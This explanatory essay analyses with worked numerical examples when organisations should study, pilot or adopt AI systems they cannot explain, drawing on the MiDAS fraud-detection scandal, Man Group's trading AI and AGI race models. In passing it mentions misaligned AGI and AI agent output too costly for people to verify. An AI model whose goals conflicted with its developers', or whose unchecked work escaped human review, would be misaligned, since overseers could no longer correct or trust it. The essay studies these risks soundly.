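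A pilot is a way of limiting the loss in advance. Suppose the owner uses the system on a tenth of the business for a year. It saves 1 million, and if it is flawed it costs 30 million, a tenth of the full loss. Suppose too that the pilot reveals a flaw 80% of the time, and that the owner adopts the system everywhere if nothing goes wrong. There is a 90% chance of gaining 41 million, an 8% chance of losing 29 million in the pilot and then stopping, and a 2% chance of missing the flaw and losing 259 million in all:

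0.9 × 41 − 0.08 × 29 − 0.02 × 259 = 36.9 − 2.3 − 5.2 = 29.4

This is almost as good as the study, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the system. But if the pilot reveals a flaw only half the time, its value falls to 22.5 million. If it does so less than about 39% of the time, the owner would do better to adopt at once.

A pilot's chance of finding a flaw depends partly on its size. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the chance of learning something rises with the number of users, quickly at first and then more slowly, until the pilot is large enough to guarantee an answer. In one version of their formula, the chance is proportional to the square root of the pilot's size. A pilot on 2.5% of the business, a quarter of the original size, would then find the flaw 40% of the time instead of 80%. It would be worth 20.4 million, hardly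 more than adopting at once, even though it would put much less money at risk. Rare flaws need especially large pilots. If a flaw spoils one loan in 10,000, a pilot of 1,000 loans has less than a 10% chance of including a bad one, and the bank would need about 30,000 loans for a 95% chance.

The owner could also run a pilot and a study in the same year. If each finds 80% of flaws and they miss flaws independently, together they find 96%. The combination is then worth 32.1 million, more than either alone. If they both miss the same flaws, the study adds its cost but finds nothing new, and the value drops to 28.4 million. An owner considering both therefore has reason to ask which flaws each could find that the other would miss.

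In Tewari's model, a pilot also teaches the organisation to prepare its data, train its staff and check the results. It beats pure waiting exactly when the expected value of these skills exceeds the pilot's cost. In the running example, the study is ahead of the pilot by only 0.4 million, so even modest skills could make the pilot the better choice.

Some organisations start small when they are unsure of a system. The investment firm Man Group did so with a trading model. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group, partly to learn about its risks before a wider release. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also recommends small experiments over a pause in AI development, so that people can identify harms while it is still possible to limit them. Small experiments are more cautious than the full adoption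 his model recommends for a reversible technology. That caution makes sense if nobody is sure beforehand that they will be able to stop.

### Flaws that stay silent

Some flaws appear only in use because they depend on how people respond. If borrowers discover that the bank's new model rewards a certain pattern of spending, some will adopt it without becoming any safer. The bank can't find this in old loan records, since those borrowers had no reason to change their spending to suit the model. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans accepts that testing in advance works better for things like drugs and buildings, which behave much as they did in the trial. A test of an AI system may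 find the direct effects but miss what happens once everybody has adjusted.

Other flaws can go unnoticed through years of use. If the bank's model wrongly approves people, some of them will miss payments within months, but others will default in the third or fourth year of the loan, after a one-year pilot has ended. If the model wrongly rejects people, the bank may never find out, however long it uses the model, because it can't see whether someone would have repaid a loan that it didn't make. To learn this, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model rejects and accept some losses.

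A weakness that appears only in a recession is even harder to find. Several good years reveal little about it, but they can make the bank more confident. They should do so only to the extent that they could have exposed the flaw. A clean study lowered the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%, but if a year of use would reveal the flaw only 10% of the time, a year without problems lowers the chance only from 10% to about 9%. The bank could instead examine how the model treats overtime pay or short-term contracts, and ask what would happen if they disappeared. Security holes are similar, since a program can work perfectly for ordinary users until an attacker finds the weak point.

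Economists have started to build these delays into their models. Guerreiro and colleagues allow the harm in the first period to differ at random from the harm in the long run, so even a successful pilot leaves some uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, treat the scale of use and the passage of time as separate sources of knowledge. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so neither a long, small pilot nor a short, large launch would reveal it. They recommend that the regulator limit how fast use can grow and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly what it wants. An organisation could set itself a similar limit, but this would only postpone full adoption unless it decided beforehand what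 evidence would justify the next increase.

A silent flaw can only be found by study, but the owner doesn't always have to wait for the study to finish. Suppose that the flaw in the running example makes the bank underestimate the risk of a recession. Each year of lending with the flawed model adds 60 million to the losses that the bank will suffer when the recession comes, after the five years are over. Until then the bank notices nothing. Adopting at once and never studying the model is again worth 20 million. Studying first is now worth slightly more than before, because a flaw that the study misses does only four years of damage:

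−1 + 0.92 × 40 − 0.02 × 240 = 31

The bank can also use the model during the year of study, and drop it if the study finds the flaw:

−1 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.08 × (10 − 60) + 0.02 × (50 − 300) = 35

Using the model while studying it is the best of the three options. It is better than studying first by 4 million, the first year's saving of 10 million minus 6 million in expected damage (a 10% chance of 60 million). This is Gans's result for lab learning when adoption is reversible. If the chance of a flaw were above one in six, or if most of the damage came in the first year, the bank should finish the study before using the model.

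## Why do organisations adopt sooner than society would choose?

An owner who pays for every loss that a hidden flaw causes should study the system in the running example before using it, because studying first is worth 29.8 million and adopting at once only 20 million. Many owners, however, can leave part of the loss to somebody else. If 60% of the 300 million falls on outsiders, the owner pays 120 million, and the sums become

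Adopt at once: 50 − 0.1 × 120 = 38

Study first: −1 + 0.92 × 40 − 0.02 × 120 = 33.4

The owner gains 4.6 million by skipping the study. The outsiders' expected loss rises from 3.6 million to 18 million, so owner and outsiders together are 9.8 million worse off. In principle, the outsiders could offer the owner 10 million to do the study, and both sides would be better off. But a bank's borrowers don't know that it is choosing between two models, and they couldn't tell in advance which borrowers a flaw would hurt.

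| Share of the loss the owner bears | Adopt at once (millions, to the owner) | Study first (millions, to the owner) | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 29.8 | Studies first |
| 70% | 29 | 31.6 | Studies first |
| 40% | 38 | 33.4 | Adopts at once |
| 10% | 47 | 36 | Adopts at once, and would do so even if it knew of the flaw |

The owner stops studying the system once its share of the loss falls below about 59%. If its share is below about 13%, its part of the loss would be smaller than the remaining savings, so it would keep using a system it knew to be flawed. Publishing evidence of the flaw would therefore stop an owner that bears 40% of the loss, but not one that bears 10%.

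### Michigan's fraud detector

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules that the agency itself had supplied, so staff could have worked out where the rules would go wrong. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit brought by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The episode shows what an adopter does when other people bear the loss, but it offers little evidence about how hard it is to find a flaw in a model that nobody can follow.

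When an employer's wage records didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. It classified people as having committed fraud if they failed to answer within 10 days, or 14 days on paper, or if they ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that the error was unintentional. MiDAS could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, did not answer a questionnaire that the system had posted to her online account. A year later the agency demanded $34,475 from her, including a $28,380 penalty.

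The rules also spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then truthfully reported no earnings would therefore appear to have hidden wages. In an interim count by the State of Michigan (2017), this averaging featured in 72% of the fraud findings the agency had overturned.

How often MiDAS was wrong depends on which cases are counted. The fullest official figures are in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Most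 of the people whom the final review cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The difference between the two reversal rates doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors, because they may have handled different kinds of case, and the court found that staff applied the same rules as the computer.

The flaw in Michigan's system made money for the state. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, when it brought in the $47 million system, and that the penalties it collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year. The owner in the running example only escapes part of the loss, whereas in Michigan part of what the claimants lost became income for the adopter.

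The agency had warnings. A consulting firm had advised it to have an examiner review each decision the system proposed, though the firm had also urged it to overcome its staff's reluctance to accuse people of fraud. According to FOX 17 (2016), the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of appealed fraud findings survived. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but 8% is still very low. The agency nevertheless kept the automatic rulings going until August 2015, by which time, Gilman writes, it faced a federal lawsuit, pressure from the federal government and heavy press coverage. Learning by deployment does little good if the organisation has no reason to act on what it learns.

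### When a rival might go first

Competition makes waiting more expensive, because borrowers who leave for a faster rival during the year of study may never come back. The bank expects later savings of 36.8 million (92% of 40 million), and its advantage from studying first is 9.8 million. Studying first loses that advantage if being late costs the bank more than about 27% of the expected savings.

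An owner that doesn't bear the whole loss adopts sooner. If it bears 70% of the loss, studying first is worth only 2.6 million more than adopting at once, and the owner will adopt at once if waiting would lose it just over 7% of later savings. External harm and *pre-emption*, acting early for fear that a rival will act first, therefore reinforce each other.

Whether two rivals can both wait depends on how much the faster one gains. Suppose two banks are both in the position described in the running example, and each bears its own losses. If one studies while the other adopts, the slower bank loses 30% of its later savings, or 11 million on average. The table shows what one bank can expect, in millions.

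| The bank's choice | If the rival studies first | If the rival adopts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Study first | 29.8 | 18.8 |
| Adopt at once, and gain all that the slower bank loses | 31.0 | 20 |
| Adopt at once, and gain half of what the slower bank loses | 25.5 | 20 |

If the faster bank gains everything the slower one loses, each bank does better by adopting at once, whatever the other does. Each then gets 20 million, although each could have had 29.8 million if both had studied first. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the faster bank gains only half of what the slower one loses, perhaps because the rest goes to borrowers through lower interest rates, a bank should adopt at once if it expects its rival to, and otherwise study first. This is a coordination game, in which the result depends on what each bank expects the other to do.

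### A race in which everybody shares the disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes rivalry to its extreme. Two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the intellectual work that people do. The winner takes most or all of the prize. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it. The leader and the follower can expect

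Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, S is the share of that value that goes to the follower, and I is the cost of deploying AGI. π is the chance that the system is safe, which grows with time spent on safety research, and D is the damage to each player if it isn't.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same for both. A player who is choosing between leading and following subtracts one line from the other, and the damage cancels out. Leading beats following as soon as V is above

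V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

D does not appear in this threshold. It does appear in the one that tells the leader whether deployment is worth anything at all:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

A numerical example shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. If deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 90%, a disaster does 300 of damage to each player and the loser gets nothing, then V_P is 11.1 and V_S is 44.4. If AGI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 13 (27 − 30 − 10) and the follower expects to lose 30. Both would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the damage is ten times greater, V_P stays at 11.1 while V_S rises to about 344. The leader then expects to lose 283 and the follower 300, so leading is still better by 17.

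Someone who cared about both players would count the damage to both and wait until AGI was worth 77.8. Tan shows that sharing the prize could lead the players to wait for the same value. In this example, the loser would need to be guaranteed 43% of the prize.

Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have a further reason to hurry. If a player puts its own chance of safety at 90% and the rival's at 85%, letting the rival go first raises its expected damage by 15. That is more than the 10 it would spend on deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

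### Does the player who waits suffer anyway?

All of this depends on the assumption that a player who waits faces the same disaster as one who deploys. Tan drops this assumption by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds back keeps the peace and loses nothing. In the example above, the threshold for acting first is then 44.4. It rises with the damage, so the fear of disaster again deters both sides. If waiting spared a player only half of the expected damage, the threshold would be about 27.8.

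Most organisations that adopt opaque outputs are closer to the standoff. When a rival bank uses a flawed credit model, the losses fall on that bank and its borrowers, and the bank that waited may gain customers. The assumption that losses are shared is more realistic if both banks rent their models from one supplier, or if one bank's failure could start a crisis that hurts careful and careless banks alike.

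Tan also assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, looks instead at the moment before the race begins, when both sides can still choose to cooperate. As Tan summarises it, the paper finds that if the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with people's) is greater than the advantage of being first, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable.

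The figures above can produce either result. When AGI is worth 30, a player who deploys expects to lose 13, while neither player expects to lose anything if both hold back. A player who trusts the other to hold back should therefore do the same. This holds throughout Tan's suicide region, since leading brings an expected loss everywhere in it. A worse disaster widens that region, but also the range of AGI values at which two players who trust each other would both wait.

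Tan replies that once a race is under way nobody expects restraint, and voluntary agreements to pause don't alter the payoffs. But this depends on how much rivals trust each other, which better information could change. Tan accepts that a leader with reliable proof that its rival is years from deploying could put safety first. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring could speed it up, because the slower player would see that it was about to lose.

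*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms competing for a patent, where a failed project costs a firm only the money it invested. Tan reports that with enough uncertainty, the option value of waiting can outweigh the fear of losing to the rival, so both firms hold back. Tan's thresholds don't account for volatility, because they compare payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan doesn't price the option to wait, leaving that for later research. Tan's model therefore explains why the prospect of a shared disaster may fail to deter firms near the end of a race, but it doesn't show that rivalry generally outweighs the value of learning more.

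### When there are too few people to check

An organisation may be unable to study all its AI outputs even if it wants to. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become the main limit on what economies gain from AI. In their theory, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification takes human time and some outcomes are slow to appear. They point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results a person could check in seconds.

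As AI agents take on longer tasks, more of the work enters what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where it is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm can then profit from unchecked output while part of the hidden risk falls on others. The supply of competent checkers may also shrink, because experts learn their trade by doing routine work as juniors, and firms automate that work first. Using one AI system to check another gives false confidence if both miss the same errors.

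The growing gap between the costs of automation and verification follows from this model's premises that the first cost falls while the second stays high. Measuring the gap would require figures for what firms spend each year on checking similar outputs. The shortage of skilled people in the 2024 survey of British financial firms fits the theory, but the survey didn't track the cost of verification. The premise that verification stays costly is also doubtful where a machine can do the checking reliably, as with a formal mathematical proof.

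A shortage of reviewers can make it worthwhile to adopt some systems without studying them. Suppose the bank in the running example acquires five such systems at the same time, for five parts of its business, and has one team that needs a year to study each. Studying the first before using it is worth 29.8 million. The second has to wait two years, which lowers its value to 20.6 million, barely more than the 20 million from adopting it immediately. For the third, studying first is worth only 11.4 million. The bank should therefore study two systems and immediately adopt the other three without a study, for a total of 110.4 million.

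With five teams it could study all five in the first year and expect 149 million. A bank that bears its own losses would therefore gain almost 39 million from four more teams, even after paying for their studies, so it has good reason to hire or train them, if they exist. But a bank that bears only 40% of the losses wouldn't use even the one team it already has. The shortage of reviewers does the most damage where the adopter can pass the harm on to others.

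### Losses the adopter cannot or need not pay

Requiring an adopter to compensate everyone it hurts is a full remedy for external harm only if the adopter can pay. If the bank had to bear the whole 300 million, it would choose the study. But a company that doesn't have 300 million can't pay it, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose only what they have invested.

Take a company with 100 million in assets. If a flaw bankrupts it, its shareholders lose the 100 million, and the injured customers go without the rest of their compensation. For the shareholders, adopting at once is worth 35 million:

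0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35

Studying first is worth 33 million:

0.9 × 39 − 0.08 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = 33

Even a law that made the company liable for all the harm would not persuade these shareholders to wait, because in this example liability would deter them only if the company had more than about 125 million to lose. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer charged more for a system that nobody had studied.

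Tan's proposal faces the same obstacle on a larger scale. Anyone who deploys AGI would first hand over a deposit, because after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect damages. They would lose the deposit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make a player as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice the damage to each player, or 600 in the example. Tan concedes that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still make players wait longer, and the rule is more practical for disasters that people survive.

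Michigan had the money to compensate its claimants. It returned what it had taken, which the agency put at about $20.8 million, but according to Michigan Public (2022) it fought paying further damages. A class action then produced a $20 million settlement. The refunds and that settlement together come to less than the $69 million a year that the state had been collecting in penalties, although some of those penalties were no doubt deserved. The total excludes a separate $55 million settlement, which Gilman mentions, over benefits that people had to repay before their appeals were over. Two contractors behind MiDAS settled for $120,000 and $60,000. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a federal appeals court sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

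Managers may also expect to leave before a loss occurs. Suppose a manager will stay for two years and receive a bonus based on savings during that time. Adopting immediately saves 20 million in those two years, while studying first saves 8.2 million on average, after subtracting the cost of the study. If a flaw would appear only in the third year, the manager benefits from adopting immediately even though the company bears the whole loss.

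The Michigan agency's leadership changed well before its lawsuits were settled. According to the appeals court's opinion on FindLaw, a new director took over in April 2014, six months after the launch. Another leadership team was in place by 2017, and the $20 million settlement came in 2022. These dates show how long after a launch an agency may have to pay, but they don't show that anybody hurried because they expected to leave. The rule-breaking under deadlines in the EY survey is more general evidence of short-term pressure, although a deadline may come from a customer rather than a manager's bonus.

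### A competitor that chose to wait

Companies in a race do sometimes delay. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

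Delaying the development of a system involves a similar trade-off to delaying the adoption of one that already exists. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be half of a three-month gap.

The effect on the race was probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks, so the model it trains in January can benefit from what its researchers learned in that time. For the same reason, the delay may have set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks.

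Lifland is more hopeful about a second measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Using its model, the group estimates that if this continued throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Repeated short waits can therefore matter more than a single long one. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that, if this applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

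Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another defended the company's refusal to stop altogether, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting things right and a rival would have only 60%. Tan's player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's reasons the same way, and Tan names Amodei as an example. Amodei rejects the description and writes that the aim is to set an example that other companies will follow, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

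Amodei also describes how caution can benefit a company. According to Amodei, many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they told the companies they had turned down, those companies became interested in it too. Amodei says customers sometimes have a similar effect. A chief executive has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible. A company whose staff or customers reward caution loses less by waiting than the running example suggests, and so does a fund whose clients won't invest until someone has explained its model to them.

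## What did trading firms do with models they could not explain?

Around 2012 Man Group worried that its clients would be like this. The London firm runs hedge funds for pension funds and other large clients. Engineers at AHL, its computer-driven trading unit, had built a machine-learning system that, in simulations, found profitable strategies that people had missed. According to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), Man usually began trading real money on its most promising ideas within weeks, because an advantage in the markets can disappear quickly. It held this system back because the engineers couldn't explain why it made its trades.

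Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee and later chief executive, knew that the system would eventually lose some of the clients' money, as any strategy does. He didn't think big clients would accept "I can't tell you why" when they asked for the reason.

### The quarantine

The system stayed in testing until 2014, when a senior portfolio manager, Nick Granger, let it trade a small amount of money from a portfolio. It made a profit, so Granger gradually gave it more, and it remained profitable at every step. By 2015 AI was generating about half the profits of AHL Dimension, one of Man's biggest funds, although it controlled only a small part of the fund's assets. By 2017 four Man funds, with $12.3 billion between them, were using AI.

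By the end of the wait, Man had validated the system, first on past data and then with real money, but still didn't understand it. In 2017 Granger still didn't know why the system made certain trades, and was pleased, because this meant it was discovering things Granger didn't know. The clients Ellis had worried about invested anyway, and Dimension more than quintupled in size. Investors elsewhere also seem to care about results. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary of research on American hedge funds, reports no sign that funds attracted more money just by disclosing that they used AI, before they had shown good returns.

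Besides the need to explain losses, doubts about the technology may have contributed to the delay. In Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Beware* (2016), AHL's chief scientist, Anthony Ledford, describes three years of building a machine-learning model despite resistance from colleagues who doubted that the technology worked. Good results in trials won them over, and AHL eventually gave the strategy hundreds of millions of dollars of clients' money. AHL also tested new algorithms with its own research money before using them for clients, according to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016), an article on the trade site Risk.net. In 2016, it was still testing deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, in this way.

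Once Man's AI was trading, engineers limited how much it could hold, what it could trade, how volatile its positions could be and how much it could spend on trading. They also built legal and risk rules into the software, and a person checked unusual trades before they went through. None of these measures requires anyone to understand the model. Man also had an "autopsy" tool that helped engineers learn why the AI had made a particular decision. The CFA Institute's *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain* (2026) points out that such tools are limited, because showing which signals influenced a trade doesn't explain why the model made it.

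### How much a good record proves

Bloomberg's account relies heavily on people with an interest in the system's success. Granger, for instance, had become AHL's chief investment officer that July. The claim that the AI made half the profits is also hard to interpret, since the AI may have done very well or the rest of the fund may have done badly. Over the three years to September 2016, Dimension returned 7.1% a year, compared with 3.2% for the average hedge fund and 11% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But in the first nine months of 2016 it lost 3.1%, while the average hedge fund gained 4.2%.

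Firms whose opaque models failed have less reason to talk to journalists. Martin Froehler, a former analyst at another quantitative firm, told Bloomberg that about 90% of machine-learning algorithms fail in live tests. No one outside Man knows how much the delay cost. If the system was as good in 2012 as it later appeared, the clients missed about two years of profits.

Luck can also produce a good record. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility. Suppose a firm accepts any strategy with a ratio of at least 1. A strategy with no real advantage will reach that over two years about once in 13 tries, so a firm that tests 50 worthless strategies for two years should expect about four to pass. If it tests them for four years, it should expect about one to pass.

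Simulations on past data are weaker evidence than live trading, especially for language models, which were trained on years of commentary about why share prices moved. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites research in which performance fell by half or more when the test used data outside the original sample. By that standard, starting with a little real money, as Man did, was a better test than more years of simulation would have been.

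### The case for refusing

Martin Lueck, by contrast, refuses in the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI* (2026) to put his company's reputation behind a system when, in his words, "I have no idea why it took these positions". Lueck, one of AHL's three founders, left Man Group in 1995, partly to give investors more information about what drove the trading models. He is now president of Aspect Capital, a hedge fund firm that manages $9 billion. Aspect's researchers can use language models to organise data or run tests, but Lueck wants them to start with a hypothesis instead of asking a machine to find relationships in the data. BNP Paribas Asset Management's *Quant investing in 2026* similarly says the firm must be able to trace every investment decision to specific data and an economic reason.

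Cliff Asness, founder of the much larger firm AQR, has moved the other way. He told the Financial Times in 2025 that AQR was "surrendering more to the machines" and using patterns its researchers sometimes couldn't explain. Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025) reports that machine learning supplied only about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund. Asness thought the change clearly worthwhile, but admitted that it had been easier because AQR was doing very well, and that it would probably be harder to explain to investors in a bad period.

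A bad period is also when the firm most needs an explanation. Even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 does worse than a safe investment in about one year out of six, so one bad year doesn't show whether it has stopped working. Lueck became known for following market trends, a strategy that profits when investors herd into or out of trades. If such a strategy loses money, its managers can check whether investors are still herding. The managers of an unexplained strategy have little evidence besides the losses. They can decide in advance how much to lose before stopping, but with any limit they will sometimes drop a sound strategy or keep using one that no longer works.

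But Lueck's rule has drawbacks. Aspect must pass up real patterns that nobody can explain, and these may be especially profitable because fewer rivals have found them. A hypothesis can also give false confidence, since people easily invent plausible reasons for patterns due to chance.

### Did the machines earn more?

If insisting on explanations costs firms a lot of profit, funds that rely on AI should earn more than others. Studies of fund returns test this only indirectly, because they group funds by their use of computers, not by whether anyone understands the trades. Trend-following funds, for example, usually trade by computer, but their strategy is easy to explain.

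The studies also have to account for funds that closed. If five funds gain 8% and another five lose 10% and close, a list of the survivors shows a gain of 8%, although the ten funds lost 1% on average. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) included closed funds when it compared "systematic" funds, which let computers trade by fixed rules, with "discretionary" funds, where people make the decisions. It found that the two types performed about equally well after adjusting for risk. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group.

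In *Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models*, Chuang and Kuan (2025) found that systematic funds did better than discretionary ones after adjusting for risk. But they compared only funds with at least 36 consecutive months of returns, which excludes those that failed early. If young systematic funds fail more often than young discretionary ones, the comparison overstates how well systematic funds did.

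The most relevant study is *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026). It counts a fund as AI-driven only if the fund's description mentions AI techniques for predicting markets and generating trading signals.

| Study | Funds | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | Over 9,000, including closed funds | 1996–2014 | Funds betting on whole markets: 4.9% a year for systematic and 1.6% for discretionary, after allowing for common risks, but systematic funds were twice as volatile. Funds betting on shares: 1.1% and 1.2% |
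| Chuang and Kuan | 5,034, each with at least 36 months of returns | 1994–2015 | Systematic funds had higher risk-adjusted returns |
| Chen and colleagues | 7,896 American funds | 2005–2024 | AI-driven funds were about 0.5 percentage points a month ahead before 2017, with no detectable lead since |

Before 2017, AI-driven funds' lead of half a percentage point a month was worth about 6% a year, so a fund that waited two years for an explanation gave up about 12% on the money involved. After 2017, the average fund would have lost nothing detectable by waiting, and funds that had adopted AI early also lost their lead. The early lead may be overstated if funds with failed AI models stopped reporting their returns. Differences between firms don't fully explain the lead, because AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same firm by about 0.35 percentage points a month.

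Generative AI may have given some hedge funds a new advantage. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted it earned 2% to 4% a year more than expected for the risks they took, while other kinds of fund gained nothing. These gains need not have come from trades that nobody could explain, because an analyst can use a chatbot to read company reports and still decide what to trade.

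AI hedge funds look worse when compared with the stock market. According to Financial News' *Some hedge funds thought AI would help them beat the market*, an index of these funds returned 9.8% a year over roughly 15 years from December 2009, against 13.7% for the S&P 500. But hedge funds often try to limit their exposure to the stock market, so comparing them with an index of shares is a poor test of whether AI helped them.

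### Why trading suits early adoption

A trading firm can usually learn from its mistakes faster than a bank, which may wait years for a borrower to default. Man's fastest systems traded several times a day, although others held a position for two weeks or more. The firm can also decide how much to risk. If a fund gives an opaque model 2% of its money, without borrowing, and switches the model off after it loses a quarter of that, the fund loses 0.5%. A firm can usually sell its positions quickly, too. According to the NBER summary, AI-driven funds mostly trade liquid assets. Trading therefore suits the pilots discussed earlier.

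Fast feedback is less useful if losses are rare and large. Bloomberg describes one of the Man system's most successful days, in August 2015, when fears about China's economy set off a sudden fall in share prices. The system had bet on a fall, then started buying after American markets had dropped about 3%, because prices had recovered after similar falls. Buying after a fall is profitable as long as prices recover, but a record from years when they did is little evidence of how the system would perform if they kept falling.

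Selling protection against market swings carries the same danger. Harvey and colleagues calculated the return from buying, every month, options that pay out if the S&P 500 moves sharply in either direction. From 1996 to 2014 this strategy had a Sharpe ratio of −1.21, so someone who sold the same options would have had a ratio of +1.21 before trading costs. A model that learned to sell them could look excellent in a calm two-year trial and then lose far more in a crash than it had made. An experienced trader could spot the danger from the list of positions without understanding how the model had chosen them.

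The collapse of Knight Capital, a large American stockbroking and trading firm, shows that a company may not be able to stop a faulty system in time. The cause was an ordinary software fault, not AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, later found that Knight's technicians had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, customer orders triggered this function, which kept sending new orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order was complete.

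Knight's staff didn't know where the trades were coming from. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made the fault worse because the old function then ran on those servers too. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. Programmers could have read every line of the code, but they didn't find the fault in time. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading without anyone having to understand the cause.

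### When many firms use similar models

Even a firm that reacts quickly may have trouble selling if its rivals use similar models and all try to sell at once. A firm could test its own model thoroughly and still miss this risk, because the risk depends on what other firms do.

In *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability* (2025), Leung, Wong and Lu of Hong Kong's central banking institution looked for signs of such crowding. They compared 2,698 AI-driven share funds with 2,374 similar funds that didn't use AI, from January 2022 to June 2024. When other AI-driven funds increased their holdings of an asset by 10%, an AI-driven fund typically increased its own by about 1.8%, compared with 1.4% for funds that didn't use AI. The similarity came from funds that used AI for the same purpose, such as predicting what assets were worth.

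Not all the AI-driven funds sold in months of market stress, however. Those that used AI to judge the mood of the market cut their holdings of risky assets by about 11%, compared with 2% for funds without AI. Those that used it to predict values, by far the larger group, bought about 2% more. The researchers relied on what funds said in their prospectuses, and people may still have made some of the decisions. The stress also came mainly from rising interest rates, so it isn't clear that the same funds would keep buying in a crash.

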